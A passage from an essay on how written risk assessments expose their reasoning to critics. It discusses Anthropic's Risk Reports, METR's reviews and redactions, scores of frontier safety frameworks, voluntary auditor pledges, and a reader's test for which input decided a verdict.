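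People who favour written procedures can accept all these cases and still prefer a document to an unrecorded impression. A critic can look for the mistake in a bad written argument, but has nothing to examine if a board approved a study because it seemed fine. Haddon-Cave could show what had gone wrong with the Nimrod partly because the unfinished hazard assessments were there to read.

Outsiders can sometimes find the mistake in a written argument before anyone is hurt. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February report, it could point to the staff survey as the weak step in the argument. If Anthropic had written only that its experts weren't worried, METR could have disagreed but couldn't have told Anthropic what to fix.

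External review of the Risk Reports is much broader than the annual compliance review. Under Anthropic's policy, external reviewers comment on whether a report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree with it and how the company could reduce the risks. They also judge whether its redactions are reasonable.

The layout of the August report should help critics. Anthropic divides its argument about misaligned models into eight numbered claims, for example that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. A section on limitations then lists ways the argument might fail. A critic who doubts one claim can say which one, and others can work out which parts of the argument depend on it.

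Finding a weak step doesn't force anyone to act on it, though. Mowshowitz complains that the August report concedes versions of his objections at several points but doesn't change its conclusions. Anthropic may have had enough other evidence to support them. But if a company can concede that one reason after another is weak without ever changing its mind, its published reasons probably weren't what persuaded it.

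### What the public can see of a review

A review also depends on what the reviewers are allowed to see and publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) draws only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but did neither.

METR had far more access, including internal data and interviews with staff, when it examined the same report's treatment of automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reader of the August report alone would have had trouble reaching that view.

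Readers can't check much of the evidence for it either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions freely and included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster.

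This is a reasonable ground for secrecy, but it means the public has to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. That is an improvement, because METR has much less to gain from a favourable answer. But most people are still relying on an expert's verdict without seeing the reasons for it.

Anthropic has since agreed to terms that should make its evaluators more independent. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that six METR employees will have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic won't be able to forbid publication, though it can ask METR to remove information in categories agreed beforehand.

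### What scores of safety frameworks can show

Someone without METR's access can still compare what AI developers have promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, scored the policies of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The researchers published quotations and reasons for all 780 scores, so a company that objects to a low score can look up the reason.

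The scores are good evidence of gaps in the policies. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, which is hard to excuse because other industries have had internal auditors for decades. Most companies also scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody has identified yet.

But the scores can't show which company is safest. The researchers assessed whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and they warn that the scoring involved subjective judgement and that a company may not do what its policy promises. A careful company with a short policy could score lower than a careless one with a thorough policy. Anthropic's score of 34% doesn't mean it is twice as safe as a company that scored 17%.

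The total also depends on the weights. Suppose a company scores 75% on governance and 15% on each of the other three parts of the assessment. Its overall score is 30% if the parts count equally and 45% if governance counts for half. The company's policy is the same in both cases, so a reader needs the separate scores to know what the total means.

Policies may also become vaguer as the law gives them more force. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for large developers that violate their own frameworks, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises only to "consider" pausing in certain circumstances is much less likely to be fined than one that promises to pause, even though the definite commitment would earn it a better score.

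### The auditors promised for December

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by the end of December 2026, after meeting the Trump administration's AI task force on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are to have minimum internal standards for the technical controls on their models by 31 January. They will also aim for an independent committee of each company's board to meet by then to review compliance with the accord they signed in September. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

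The phrase "model safety" suggests that the auditors will look at more than procedure. But the companies must hire them a month before the minimum standards are due, and those standards are internal. An auditor could end up checking whether a company follows its own rules, much as Power described.

An auditor who wanted to do more than check compliance would have few agreed rules to apply, whereas an accountant can compare a company's books with established standards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on managing the risks of the most advanced AI, and warns that some emerging practices among developers may undermine established risk management. The auditor would therefore have to judge how good a company's argument is. That judgement would be far more useful than a compliance check, but the company could more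 easily dismiss it as one person's opinion.

Hiring an outsider doesn't guarantee a proper review. The Ministry of Defence had the technology company QinetiQ as its independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, but Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had signed off BAE Systems' work without reading any of BAE's reports.

### A test for readers

A reader can test whether a document reveals or hides a judgement by asking which input determined the verdict and what change in that input would have reversed it. The table applies this test to some examples from earlier sections.

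| Document | Input that decided the verdict | Change that would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Steel's calculation for the pandemic study | The chance that the study would help in time | A chance below about 1 in 333 million |
| The comparison of two psychiatric drugs | The weight for secondary psychological problems | A weight below 0.5 |
| The tick-box for reasonable risks on the UT Southwestern form | Not given | Not given |
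| The summary of Anthropic's February cost-benefit test | Risk ratings of "very low" and "low" | Not given |

The first two documents could still be badly wrong. Steel's critics might put the chance of success at 1 in a billion, and a psychiatrist might give secondary problems a weight of 0.3. But because the numbers are written down, these people would know exactly what they were disagreeing about. They couldn't have the same argument over a ticked box, because it doesn't show the estimate behind it.

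Events sometimes reveal an input that mattered, as when Anthropic found that its biological filters hadn't run on some contractor conversations. San Juan 8's *La IA que preocupa a sus propios creadores* reports that about 50,000 people took part. Anthropic later rechecked the conversations and found 1,197 that might be worrying. After reviewing by hand those that weren't tests of its own defences, it reported no clearly worrying use that had given anyone significant help towards a weapon. It still raised its risk rating because it had believed the filters were on, which showed readers that the earlier rating had depended on them.

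In the dispute about automated research, readers can see what would change the verdict but can't check the deciding figure, because Anthropic has redacted most of the reasoning. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI) reports METR's best estimate that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR gave a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. The best estimate is close to the doubling in Anthropic's threshold, so a slightly different figure could put the company above or below it.

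Some decisions depend on a combination of factors. A board might refuse a study because it has a moderate risk, a weak design and a hurried consent process, though it would have tolerated any two of these. The board can still write that down, so the investigator knows that fixing any one of them is enough.

A committee could invent a reversal point after making its decision, just as it could invent reasons. This is harder if it has to name the point before it sees the results. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly above the limit that Anthropic had set in advance for one of its research tests, so outsiders could tell that Anthropic had based its decision on the staff survey and not on the test.

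An ethics board could meet this standard by adding one sentence to its minutes. For the spinal-fluid study, it might write that it expected about 15 severe headaches per 100 volunteers and would have refused the study at 25. If 8 of the first 20 volunteers then had severe headaches, the staff would know the board needed to review the study again.
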